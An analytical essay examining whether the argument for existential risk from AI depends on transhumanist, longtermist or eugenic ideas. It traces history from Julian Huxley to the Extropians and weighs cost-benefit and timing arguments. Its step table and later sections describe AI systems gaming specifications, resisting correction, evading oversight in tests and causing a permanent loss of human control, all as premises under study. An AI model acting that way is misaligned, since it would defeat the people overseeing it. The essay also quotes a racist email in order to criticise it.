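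They also object to false precision. A probability can be a measured frequency, like that of a coin landing heads, or a personal judgment, and all estimates of the chance of extinction from AI are judgments. Longtermists may then multiply the estimate by the number of people who could ever live. For example, a project might lower the chance of extinction by one in a million, while the same money spent elsewhere would save 100,000 lives for certain. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the project saves 8,000 lives on average, so the money does more good elsewhere. Including 10 million billion future people raises that average to about 10 billion lives, which makes the project the far better choice.

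This is a serious objection to setting priorities by tiny, uncertain probabilities, but it has much less force if the probability is large. A project that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million living people on average, which makes it valuable even without counting future generations. Brennan and Häggström both think the probability is large in the case of AI. Brennan says that no significant number of people have reorganised their lives around a one-in-a-billion chance of dangerous AI. Häggström still accepts the longtermist argument for AI safety but has become less keen to use it in public, because it's simpler to tell people that they and their families could die within years. Their reply depends on whether the large estimates deserve any trust.

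The remaining fault is an illusion of neutrality. Almost everybody opposes human extinction, so a framework built around preventing it looks impartial. But Loi and colleagues argue that it gives too little weight to whatever is harder to count than deaths, such as dignity and rights. They suspect that it also gives too little weight to complicated causes. For example, human rights violations could weaken democracies, which could then fail to cooperate against some later threat. Longtermists pay this route less attention than misaligned AI, perhaps because it is harder to model, though Loi and colleagues admit that the suspicion needs empirical research. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) offers the idea some support, proposing several ways in which the harms of present systems could make other existential risks worse.

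Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) provide some evidence that the outlook has reached academic journals. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that calculated odds and dates were very common. One paper argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. A considerable share of the papers discussed consciousness or sentience, and almost none discussed chips, investment, ownership or politics. They searched for phrases such as "existential risk" and "rogue AI", so they would have missed technical work that doesn't use that language. They also note that critics seem to publish elsewhere. The material on consciousness is easy to discard, since none of the five steps requires a conscious machine.

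### A verdict on each premise

*Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* suggests how to separate good ideas from bad ones that have become "knotted together". It uses the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a concept, which is a general idea such as justice, and a conception, which is one detailed interpretation of that idea. AI safety would be the concept, and the movement's version, with its particular view of AGI's place in human history, would be one conception. People can reject that conception and develop another one for AI safety.

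Separating the AI risk argument from its pedigree means taking its steps one at a time and asking what people who reject the movement's values could check in each.

| Step | What outsiders can check | What may depend on the movement's outlook |
|---|---|---|
| People build AI far more capable than any human | How well systems do particular tasks | The belief that all abilities rise together, or that somebody is bound to build such a system |
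| Training does not reliably give the intended goals | Experiments, including cases of specification gaming, in which a system scores well without doing what its designer wanted | The belief that even small errors in goals would be disastrous |
| A system with the wrong goals resists correction | Whether systems avoid shutdown or evade oversight in tests | The picture of AI as a single agent with one fixed goal |
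| People fail to correct the problem in time | How companies and governments have handled earlier dangers | The estimated odds, especially if they ignore politics and institutions |
| Extinction or a permanent loss of control follows | Whether people could survive or regain control | Counting unborn posthumans among the losses |

Torres divides the last step in much this way. Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* distinguishes the everyday meaning of "existential risk" from the definition tied to the TESCREAL ideologies. Swoboda and colleagues use the everyday meaning.

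Someone who reaches a mixed verdict can accept the warning but reject the probability attached to it. Suppose two readers each give the first three steps an 80 per cent chance, each step given the ones before it, but one gives the fourth step 80 per cent and the other gives it 10. The chance of catastrophe is then at most 41 per cent for the first reader and about 5 per cent for the second. These are upper limits because people might still survive or regain control after all four steps. Even if both readers accept the same experiments about how AI systems behave, neither can present the final figure as a finding.

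A reader can misuse this procedure by moving any unwelcome claim into the right-hand column. It works only if people decide what would count as a check before they know the result, and if they treat low estimates as strictly as high ones. A critic who calls the risk negligible is also making a personal judgment that is not based on a measured frequency.

### Where the positions part

On seven factual questions it makes a difference whether the argument is tainted, as race science was, separable, as statistics was, or mixed:

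1. Historians should find a direct line from Julian Huxley's eugenics to present warnings about AI if the argument is tainted, and a line that leads more to the movement's hopes than to its warnings if it is mixed, while a separable argument could have either history.
2. Without transhumanist and longtermist values, a tainted argument should collapse, a separable one should lose nothing, and a mixed one should keep its warning but lose its claim to come before other problems.
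3. A tainted argument should turn out to need a single scale of intelligence like the one behind IQ, a separable one only systems that beat people at certain tasks, and a mixed one the single scale for its most extreme forecasts alone.
4. Researchers with no stake in AI risk should seldom meet specification gaming if the argument is tainted, should meet it often and in more capable systems too if it is separable, and should meet it often but learn little from it about extinction if the argument is mixed.
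5. Outsiders who share the conclusion should turn out to have learned it from the movement if the argument is tainted, to have reached it on their own if it is separable, and to have reached only the worry about control on their own if it is mixed.
6. Probability estimates should follow people's hopes and loyalties if the argument is tainted and the evidence if it is separable, whereas a mixed argument should produce agreement about how AI systems behave and wide disagreement about the odds of doom.
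7. Advocates' past predictions should have mostly failed if the argument is tainted and mostly held up if it is separable, and if it is mixed they should have done better on how AI systems behave than on dates and disasters.

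## How far the line from Julian Huxley's eugenics to AI risk holds

Critics draw a line from eugenics to AI risk that starts with Julian Huxley, a British biologist and eugenicist who gave transhumanism its name. Around 1990, a group of futurists called the Extropians, based mostly in California, took up the word and began to discuss future technology on a mailing list. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on that list before they became leading advocates of the AI risk argument.

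Links like these may consist of only a shared word, of shared members, or of an idea that people in the later movement took from the earlier one. Shared members can bring their friends and prejudices with them without bringing a theory. The AI risk argument would depend on eugenics, in the way race science depended on its founders' assumptions, only if one of the argument's five steps contained an idea taken from eugenics.

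### Huxley as a eugenicist

Huxley was involved in organised eugenics for most of his career. *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (Dunér, 2025) lists his posts in Britain's Eugenics Society: fellow from 1925, council member from 1931, vice-president from 1937 to 1944 and president from 1959 to 1962. He lectured to the society in 1936 and 1962. Late in life he promoted "pre-adoption", in which a couple would have a child by artificial insemination from a donor selected for his qualities. He became president two years after publishing his best-known essay on transhumanism, so he had not given up eugenics by then.

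Huxley was one of the scientists who turned against race science before the Second World War. He had written about Black Americans in racist terms in the 1920s, but in *We Europeans* (1935) he and the anthropologist Alfred Haddon attacked Nazi racial theory and proposed replacing the word "race", as applied to people, with "ethnic group". After the war he became the first director-general of UNESCO and wrote a pamphlet setting out an evolutionary philosophy for it, which the organisation declined to adopt. In the pamphlet he also asked UNESCO to have eugenics studied carefully, so that what was then unthinkable might become thinkable.

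Huxley thus stopped ranking races but still wanted to breed better people. Dunér concludes that the eugenics in Huxley's later transhumanism was not based on race and did not necessarily involve coercion. If transhumanists inherited anything from him, it was the hope of improving individuals and the species. That hope raises its own moral problems, but it is different from the claim about innate racial differences that researchers tested and rejected.

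### When transhumanism got its name

Many writers mistakenly date the word "transhumanism" to 1927. The original journal version of *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005) helped spread the mistake by attributing Huxley's definition to his 1927 book *Religion Without Revelation*. The current version gives the correct source, a 1957 essay collection. The confusion probably arose because Huxley also published a revised edition of *Religion Without Revelation* in 1957.

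Huxley had been using the word since 1951. Dunér found a private note of 11 February that year in which Huxley asked, "Why not Transhumanism for the religion of the future?" Huxley wrote that he had met the word "transhuman" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*. He first used "transhumanism" in public that April, in a lecture in Washington. *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme* (2016), a French study of the word, also dates it to the 1951 lecture rather than to 1927.

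Dating Huxley's first use of the word "transhumanism" to 1951 instead of 1927 does little to help transhumanism's defenders, because he had worked out most of the ideas much earlier under names such as "scientific humanism". The number of people who came up with the word is a stronger reason to doubt that it proves descent from Huxley. The examples below are from Dunér.

| Date | Who | What they meant |
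|---|---|---|
| 1814 | Henry Francis Cary, translating Dante | "Transhuman": the change a person undergoes on the way to heaven |
| 1937 | Jean Coutrot, a French engineer | *Transhumanisme*: people of different groups uniting under one ideology |
| Late 1930s onwards | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and later a friend of Huxley | "Trans-human": a future joining together of thinking beings |
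| 1940 | W. D. Lighthall, a Canadian writer | "Transhumanism", in an article for the Royal Society of Canada |
| 1951 | Huxley | "Transhumanism": humanity overcoming its limits by directing its own development |
| 1974 | F. M. Esfandiary, a futurist in New York | "Transhuman": a person in transition to a posthuman future |
| 1990 | Max More, founder of the Extropians | "Transhumanism": using science and technology to carry intelligent life beyond its human form |

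Julian Huxley's *Transhumanism*, the essay that made the word known, contains very little that bears on AI. Huxley writes that humanity has become "managing director" of evolution without asking for the job. He wants people to develop their abilities through better education, better surroundings and techniques of spiritual development. His eugenic views show when he says that people should aim at "quality of people, not mere quantity", and he demands a policy against population growth, the one disaster he warns of. He never mentions computers or intelligent machines. He also assumes that people will stay in charge of evolution, whereas the AI risk argument is about how they could lose control.

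Huxley comes closer to modern AI forecasts in a graph from 1917, which Dunér reproduces. It shows evolution speeding up sharply at a "critical point", where mental abilities begin to matter more for survival than bodily ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later divided cosmic history into similar phases, ending with a universe full of intelligence. This resemblance does not show that Kurzweil got the idea from Huxley. People who expect AI to improve explosively also reason differently. They usually start from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one. That argument may be wrong, but it does not rely on Huxley.

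### What the Extropians took from Huxley

Max More, a British philosopher who moved to California, co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. He has said that his movement coined "transhumanism" independently and that Huxley's use of the term came to light only years later. Dunér's evidence makes this hard to accept as it stands. In 1991 More published a glossary in the magazine that credited "transhuman" to Huxley and "transhumanism" to More. A second glossary, in 1993, left Huxley out. A book More recommended to readers in 1990 also mentions Huxley's "trans-humans".

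More therefore knew of a connection early on, but it is harder to say whether he learned his philosophy from Huxley. Elise Bohan, who has written a history of transhumanism, calls the supposed link an "error". Dunér replies that Bohan relied on remarks by More and by the artist Natasha Vita-More, another leading transhumanist. He finds a real continuity in the belief that the human species is unfinished and should take control of its own evolution. But he thinks the movement would most likely have taken the same course if Huxley had never coined the word. On this view, Huxley was early to express an outlook that many people were reaching through Darwinism, modern biology and science fiction.

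Ordinary members of the movement don't seem to have treated Huxley as a founder. In April 1998, ten years after *Extropy* began, Quinn (1998), in *The first transhumanist*, asked the mailing list whether anyone there was familiar with Huxley's writing. Quinn later quoted a reply that called Huxley an important thinker about evolution whose ideas on culture had lately been neglected. A single exchange can't show what several hundred people had read, but members would hardly need to ask one another whether they knew the work of a recognized founder.

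The evidence of continuity is stronger for attitudes to reproduction. In 1935 the eugenicist Herbert Brewer argued that parents who chose a sperm donor for his qualities would feel a deeper bond with the child, because the child would embody their ideals. Dunér compares this with a 2003 paper in which Bostrom suggested that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom genetic enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy. Transhumanists leave such choices to parents rather than the state, and Huxley was moving toward that position in his later years.

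Critics can reasonably call this a milder form of eugenics, and some bioethicists who support it use the word themselves. But it concerns which children people should have, and accepting or rejecting it doesn't commit a person to any view about whether AI is dangerous.

### How superintelligent machines came in

In Bostrom's history, improving humans and building intelligent machines are largely separate subjects. The first includes the biologist J. B. S. Haldane's 1923 prediction that genetics would make people taller, healthier and smarter, and Huxley's new word, "transhumanism". The second runs from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots destroy the people who made them, to Good and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Bostrom does not present any of the writers on machines as a follower of Huxley.

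Bostrom is not a neutral source, since he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, partly to make the movement more respectable. In his history of the movement, he introduces Huxley as a distinguished biologist, the first head of UNESCO and a founder of the World Wildlife Fund. He does not mention that Huxley was about to become president of the Eugenics Society when he gave transhumanism its name, or mention the society at all. He describes eugenics at some length elsewhere in the history, including the forced sterilisation of some 64,000 Americans, but treats it as a crime of the period rather than as part of transhumanism's past.

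The two subjects came together on the Extropians' mailing list, where the evidence of shared membership is strong. Bostrom recalls that many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. Yudkowsky, a young regular on the list, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now MIRI) in 2000. Dunér lists the institute among the organisations close to transhumanism, along with the Extropy Institute and the World Transhumanist Association.

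The institute's original purpose was to bring superintelligence about sooner. Yudkowsky then believed that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what was right and act on it, so the main danger was delay. This view suited the Extropians, whose official principles included "dynamic optimism". Over the next few years he decided he had been badly wrong, because a system can be extremely good at reaching its goals whatever they are. The institute turned to the problem of giving AI the right goals, and two decades later it was calling for a halt.

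Transhumanism is probably why Yudkowsky was thinking about superintelligence at the age of 20, and why he needed so little persuading that people would build it. The Extropians badly wanted such machines, so their early confidence is almost worthless as evidence for the first step. But Yudkowsky reached the second and third steps by giving up the hopeful part of what the movement had taught him, so it is difficult to explain those steps as products of the same hope.

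Members could still have had other motives. Torres points to their belief that they are saving the world, an ambition that the prospect of catastrophe can serve as well as the prospect of paradise. But the economist Robin Hanson was on the same mailing list, and Bostrom remembers him as one of its more thoughtful regulars. Hanson became one of Yudkowsky's most persistent opponents, arguing that AI would probably advance gradually across the whole economy rather than through a single system suddenly overtaking everybody. Members of this small group later disagreed about how dangerous AI was, as did the wider set of people whom Torres calls TESCREALists. The history fits the mixed position best on this point, because transhumanism led directly to the hope for superintelligence and only indirectly to the fear of it.

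### Bostrom's email and "dysgenic" pressures

The most damaging evidence from the mailing list is an email Bostrom wrote in the mid-1990s, as a student in London. In a discussion of offensive language, he wrote that "Blacks are more stupid than whites". *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* (Gault and Pearson, 2023) reports that he added that he liked the sentence and thought it was true, and that he also used a racial slur.

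Bostrom published the email in January 2023, after hearing that somebody was searching the archive. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he calls it disgusting, says he apologised at the time, within 24 hours, and denies that it represents his views "then or now". He attributes some differences in cognitive ability to unequal access to education, nutrition and health care. On whether genes also contribute to differences between groups, he says he has no expertise and leaves the question to others. He says he doesn't support eugenics as people commonly understand the term, but favours wide parental choice, including some enhancements. Oxford University investigated, and in August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

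Many readers thought Bostrom's apology conceded too little. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of human genetic modification, argues in *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* that he objects to eugenics only when the state imposes it, and still holds the eugenicist beliefs that intelligence is heritable and objectively measurable. Some effective altruists saw the apology as proof that he still held eugenicist ideas, while others blamed whoever had gone looking for the email. One participant in *Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, a discussion on the movement's forum, feared that the affair would put off new members and donors.

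Another comment in that discussion suggests where the email's claim may have come from. If Bostrom wrote the email around 1996, it came just after the height of the dispute over *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray discussed race and IQ. The Extropians could have picked up hereditarianism (the view that differences in intelligence, including those between groups, are largely inherited) from this bestseller rather than from Huxley, who had attacked racial theories sixty years earlier. So although the email is strong evidence that racist ideas circulated among future AI risk advocates, it is weak evidence that they got those ideas through the line Gebru and Torres describe.

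A clearer inheritance appears in Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, which includes "dysgenic" pressures in its list. Bostrom raises the possibility that civilisation depends on having enough intellectually talented people, and that in some places such people have fewer children than others. This is an old eugenicist worry. Ronald Fisher gave about a third of his 1930 book on natural selection to human populations and emphasised the low birth rate of the upper classes. Bostrom considered the danger serious enough to list, but not pressing. He noted that IQ scores had risen over the twentieth century and that human evolution was probably too slow for any decline to matter before other developments made the question irrelevant.

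The same paper has a separate entry for badly programmed superintelligence. Bostrom imagines people giving a superintelligent machine a mathematical problem, which it solves by converting all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The example illustrates that a machine can follow its instructions exactly and still do something terrible. That point doesn't depend on whether talented people have too few children, so removing the paper's "dysgenic" entry would not have required changing the entry on superintelligence.

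Bostrom's email and this paper are relevant to how far to trust his judgment. They may also show that he thought intelligence could be ranked from low to high, which would matter if the AI risk argument depended on such a ranking.

### Race science in the community since

The philosopher David Thorstad has looked for this attitude in the communities that grew up around Yudkowsky and effective altruism. His series of blog posts on "human biodiversity", a name that defenders of race science often use for their views, covers rationalist blogs, the forum LessWrong, and Manifest, a forecasting conference in Berkeley whose 2024 speakers included several writers known for such views. He argues that these communities have treated race science more favorably than its scientific record deserves.

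Some members have answered him and other critics by pointing out that Manifest was not an effective altruist event. Others have said that inviting a speaker doesn't mean agreeing with them, and that people who want to reason well have to be free to discuss unpopular claims. But some effective altruists also complained about the speakers, and the debate itself can drive people away. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's apology for an old email* (2023) says its writer found arguments about race and IQ so stressful that they decided to stay out of the comments. If the people with the most reason to object leave, those who remain may mistake their own agreement for the result of open debate.

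This evidence counts against the movement regardless of its intellectual ancestry. Advocates often ask outsiders to trust their probability estimates because their community is unusually careful about evidence. Race science is a fair test of that claim, since geneticists and anthropologists have studied it for decades. A community that keeps reopening the question on poor grounds deserves less trust on questions where nobody can check its answers, such as how likely people are to fail to correct a dangerous AI in time.

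### Hughes and Sennesh's counter-history

James Hughes and Eli Sennesh reject the whole lineage. In a 2023 essay they compared the TESCREAL account to a conspiracy theory, because it joins movements with different aims and politics into one story with a hidden purpose. They instead placed radical hopes for technology in a left-wing tradition going back to the Enlightenment. Their version is also an insider's, since Hughes helped run the World Transhumanist Association and built up much of its international network.

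Transhumanism has had left-wing ancestors. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal, whose 1929 book imagined space colonies and artificial body parts, were both committed socialists for much of their lives. But being left-wing did not rule out supporting eugenics. Dunér names Haldane with Huxley among the scientists who went on arguing for it after the Second World War, and Bostrom writes in his own history that many progressives feared the survival of the "unfit". Dunér also doubts that the history of transhumanism should start with the Enlightenment. The Marquis de Condorcet could speculate in the eighteenth century about people living ever longer, but nobody could propose to direct human evolution until there was a theory of evolution.

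Hughes and Sennesh are therefore more convincing when they show that Gebru and Torres's line is one of several than when they offer a cleaner one to replace it. Dunér warns that historians looking for early transhumanists tend to mistake resemblances for connections, and both sides in this dispute are tempted to do the same. Which side chose the better ancestors hardly matters for the AI risk argument. The fear of uncontrollable machines has to be traced through people who were thinking about machines, whereas Condorcet was thinking about lifespans, Haldane about heredity and artificial wombs, and Huxley about a species fulfilling its destiny.

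## Whether the argument depends on transhumanist values

Bostrom's warning about badly programmed machines owes little to Julian Huxley, but he did write transhumanist hopes into his definition of the danger. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, he defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He then sorted the possible disasters into four kinds:

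- In a bang, intelligent life from Earth dies out fairly suddenly.
- In a crunch, human life goes on, but people lose for good the chance to become posthuman.
- In a shriek, somebody becomes posthuman, but in a way that achieves very little of what was possible and desirable.
- In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything people value.

Bostrom would count a crunch as an existential disaster even if it hurt nobody. One of his examples is "technological arrest", in which becoming posthuman turns out to be too hard. People in that world could live as well as people do today. But he thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

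Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) revised the scheme but kept this feature. One of its new categories is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity". Torres, writing in Truthdig, quotes Bostrom's definition of this: "a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum" possible. By this definition, a world that permanently gave up dangerous technology for safety could cause an existential catastrophe.

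Torres noted in the 2015 essay *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that writers more often used the term in its plain sense of human extinction. Torres wrote the essay for IEET, a think tank that Bostrom co-founded.

### Astronomical waste and Torres's reading of "alignment"

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, imagined technology advanced enough to support a vast population of happy people across the reachable universe. Every year of delay in getting there means that some of those lives never happen. Bostrom nevertheless argued that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put safety ahead of speed. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, a year's delay wastes a billionth of it, whereas raising the chance of getting there at all by one percentage point gains a hundredth of it, as much as avoiding 10 million years of delay. He defined safety as "the probability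 that colonization will eventually occur", which doesn't directly concern the survival of people alive today.

Torres's *AI Safety, Explained* (September 2026) builds an argument on this way of thinking. Early transhumanists could have responded to the dangers of new technology by calling for a ban, as the computer scientist Bill Joy roughly did in 2000. But a ban would also have prevented the posthuman future they wanted, so they set out to make superintelligence safe instead. Torres then reasons from definitions. Alignment means making sure that a superintelligence does not cause an existential catastrophe, and an existential catastrophe is any outcome in which a cosmic posthuman utopia never arrives. An "aligned" superintelligence is therefore one that delivers the utopia.

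This doesn't follow, because an AI can avoid ruining a possible future without bringing that future about. Researchers also commonly use "alignment" more modestly, to mean getting a system to pursue what its makers or users intend. People could ask an aligned AI to find a malaria vaccine and then switch the AI off, without coming any closer to being posthuman. Torres has a stronger case about motives, and limits the charge to the field "as traditionally conceived". Yudkowsky wrote of a "glorious transhumanist future", and Bostrom's remark about colonisation shows what he hoped safety would make possible.

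Torres had already argued that success could end the human species, and gives another reason in the October 2026 essay *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. Some people who want to become posthuman expect unmodified humans to live on alongside them. Torres finds this totally implausible, because ordinary people would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources that posthumans wanted.

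That reasoning is very close to the AI risk argument, with enhanced people in place of machines. In both, more capable beings have their own uses for the resources that people need, and people can't stop them. Anyone Torres persuades on this point already has a reason to fear an unaligned superintelligence. Whether humans would also die out after a success depends on whether posthumans would care about the people they came from, and Torres gives little reason to rule out that they would.

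### Three readers with different values

One way to test whether an argument depends on a value is to give it to people who don't hold that value and see where they stop agreeing. The AI risk argument could be tested on three hypothetical readers. The first cares only about people now alive. The second wants humanity to stay as it is, with no posthumans or uploaded minds. The third is a longtermist who gives future people as much weight as present ones.

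The first four steps of the AI risk argument, from the building of far more capable AI to the failure to correct it in time, are predictions, and a reader's values don't affect whether they are true. Transhumanist hopes may be part of why companies build such systems, but then only the builders need to have those hopes. The second reader could detest the project and still expect it to succeed.

Torres, for example, has changed position on whether AI would kill everyone while continuing to reject a posthuman utopia. In the 2023 Truthdig article, Torres wrote that nobody should care about losing such a utopia, but that people should of course care about extinction because they and their families would die. Torres had once found the arguments for an AI apocalypse somewhat convincing but by then doubted them, because nobody had plausibly explained how an AI could kill everyone. Two years later,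 Torres accepted that an uncontrollable superintelligence probably would.

The readers begin to disagree at the last step, because "a permanent loss of control" is not equally bad for all of them.

| Outcome | Reader who cares only about people now alive | Reader who wants humanity to stay as it is | Longtermist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | A disaster: 8 billion deaths | A disaster: the deaths and the end of the species | A disaster, mostly because of the people who would never live |
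| People live comfortably under an AI they can't remove | Perhaps acceptable | Probably a disaster | A disaster if it rules out a much better future |
| Humanity never builds superintelligence | A loss only if it would have made present lives longer or better | Welcome | A possible disaster |
| Posthumans peacefully take humanity's place over centuries | Of little concern | A disaster | Possibly a success |

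All three agree about the first outcome, which is enough to make the risk important. A measure that lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by only 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 5 per cent to 4.9 per cent, would save on average 8 million of the 8 billion people now alive (0.001 × 8 billion). Everyone now alive will die eventually, so it may be fairer to count years. If people have 40 years left on average, the measure would save 320 million years of life. The weakest part of this calculation is the 0.1-point reduction, because nobody can measure it.

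### The case from ordinary public spending

Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on a small reduction in people's risk of death. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, applied it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They proposed measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They assumed that these would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points, and calculated the benefit as follows:

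1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people over the decade, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe.
2. With 330 million Americans, the measures would save a little over 180,000 American lives on average.
3. The US Department of Transportation values saving one life at $7 million or more, which makes the total about $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit came only at the end of the decade, discounting it by 7 per cent a year would reduce it to $646 billion.

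About 80 per cent of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today. The measures would therefore be worth their cost even if future generations were given no weight. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics, and they expect AI safety and governance to need at most about $10 billion. By their cautious estimates, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

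Shulman and Thornley's argument doesn't depend on longtermist values, but it relies on longtermists' estimates. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, and Thornley worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They took their main figure for AI, a 10 per cent chance of existential catastrophe within a century, from Toby Ord. They also cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Their conclusion would hold even if the risk were much lower than either figure, but it wouldn't persuade somebody who thinks the risk is practically zero.

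The best-known public warning assumes even less. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies. The signatories called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They gave no probability and said nothing about future generations. The Irish Times' *Mitigating risk of ‘extinction’ from AI technology should be ‘global priority’* (2023) pointed out that they also didn't say what might become extinct. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war makes it much more natural to think of ordinary people dying, though a signatory could in theory have been thinking of posthuman descendants.

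### How much extinction should outweigh present harms

Even that one sentence contains a judgment about priorities, and critics objected to it the day the statement came out. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that the greatest risks from a technology have usually come from the people who control it.

For a reader who cares only about people now alive, saving eight million expected lives is valuable, but a programme certain to save 10 million for the same money would be better. For a longtermist, hardly anything is worth as much as reducing existential risk. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that lowering this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

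The two readers also differ over catastrophes that leave survivors. Truthdig reports that Yudkowsky, when asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, answered that enough had to survive to form a viable breeding population, because there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". A reader who values only the living would consider killing nearly everyone almost as bad as extinction.

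Shulman and Thornley think the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. For example, a government could pay researchers large salaries not to work on slightly dangerous technologies, or train people to live in sealed underground colonies and rebuild civilisation after a disaster. It could cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for this. They doubt any democracy would keep such a policy, and argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce the risk by almost as much.

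Without longtermist values, there is therefore still reason to worry about AI, but whether it should take priority over other dangers depends on how probable an AI catastrophe is. This result falls between the separable position and the mixed one.

### Slowing AI down or stopping it

People's values also affect what they should do about the risk, sometimes in surprising ways. In 2026 Bostrom set future generations aside and asked when people now alive should want superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumed that they have 40 years left on average. He also assumed that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live about 1,400 more years. If launching the system has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises average life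 expectancy whenever

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. If it added no years and did not improve quality of life, any risk would be too much.

In more detailed versions, Bostrom lets safety research lower the risk while people wait. The best delay is usually less than ten years, and can be zero, unless the starting risk is very high and safety research is slow. Bostrom often favours reaching the necessary capability fast and then pausing briefly before full use. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned in an added note that finding the best date all things considered also requires weighing factors he left out.

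In these calculations, longtermism favours patience, though critics of the movement might expect it to encourage recklessness. A few decades of safety research would take little from a future of a billion years. The transhumanist hope of living for centuries favours speed, and someone who rejects both values has little reason to hurry. But longtermism does not justify waiting forever, because never building the technology could count as permanent stagnation.

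In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. At the 97 per cent limit, people would trade 40 fairly secure years for a 3 per cent chance of 1,400, and Häggström thinks hardly anyone would accept that trade. He adds that many people care about future generations, whom the calculation ignores, and that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom and Häggström could use the same value of x in the formula and still disagree about what to do.

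A reader who wants humanity to stay as it is would probably choose a permanent ban, as Torres does. A conditional ban can attract people with very different values. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. More than 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. A longtermist could sign because the ban might end one day, and someone who wants no posthumans could sign hoping that the public never agrees to lift it.

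### Who counts as protected

In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro tested whether AI safety research protects everybody equally, as people might assume because extinction would kill everybody. They used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of the total to 6.4 per cent. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none named Black communities. About 11 per cent mentioned any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of AI ethics papers. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether researchers call a harm a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is.

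Silva and Oduro's count of zero partly reflects their method. They told the models to classify research on social bias as ethics unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem with the most advanced AI, so few papers about racism could have entered the safety group. They acknowledge this and offer other measures. The most useful one covers all 254 papers about race, however the models classified them, and finds that only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety.

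Most of the safety papers also have little to do with extinction. About 72 per cent were about how models work internally, how to provoke them into harmful answers, or how to train them to behave as intended. Only 28 papers were about keeping control of AI systems, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks rarely have reason to name any community, so these counts are weak evidence of whom safety researchers want to save.

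Silva and Oduro have stronger evidence that some safety measures harm people. In several papers, researchers found that toxic-language filters, and some training meant to make models behave better, disadvantaged racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. They presented these findings as ethics, not safety. Most AI companies' safety frameworks also set thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control but none for racial discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it. A company could add such a threshold without changing its estimate of extinction risk, so leaving it out is a decision about which people and harms to take seriously.

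## Whether the argument needs a single scale of intelligence

The AI risk argument begins with the prediction that people will build AI systems far more capable than any human. This seems to assume that minds can be ranked from less to more capable, and the people who did most to popularise that idea were eugenicists who wanted to rank their fellow citizens. If the argument needs their scale, eugenics has supplied part of its content as well as some of its early supporters' prejudices.

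### How intelligence became a ranking

Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, makes this charge with some care in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). He examines what people have used the idea of intelligence for, rather than what intelligence is, and argues that they have often used it to justify power.

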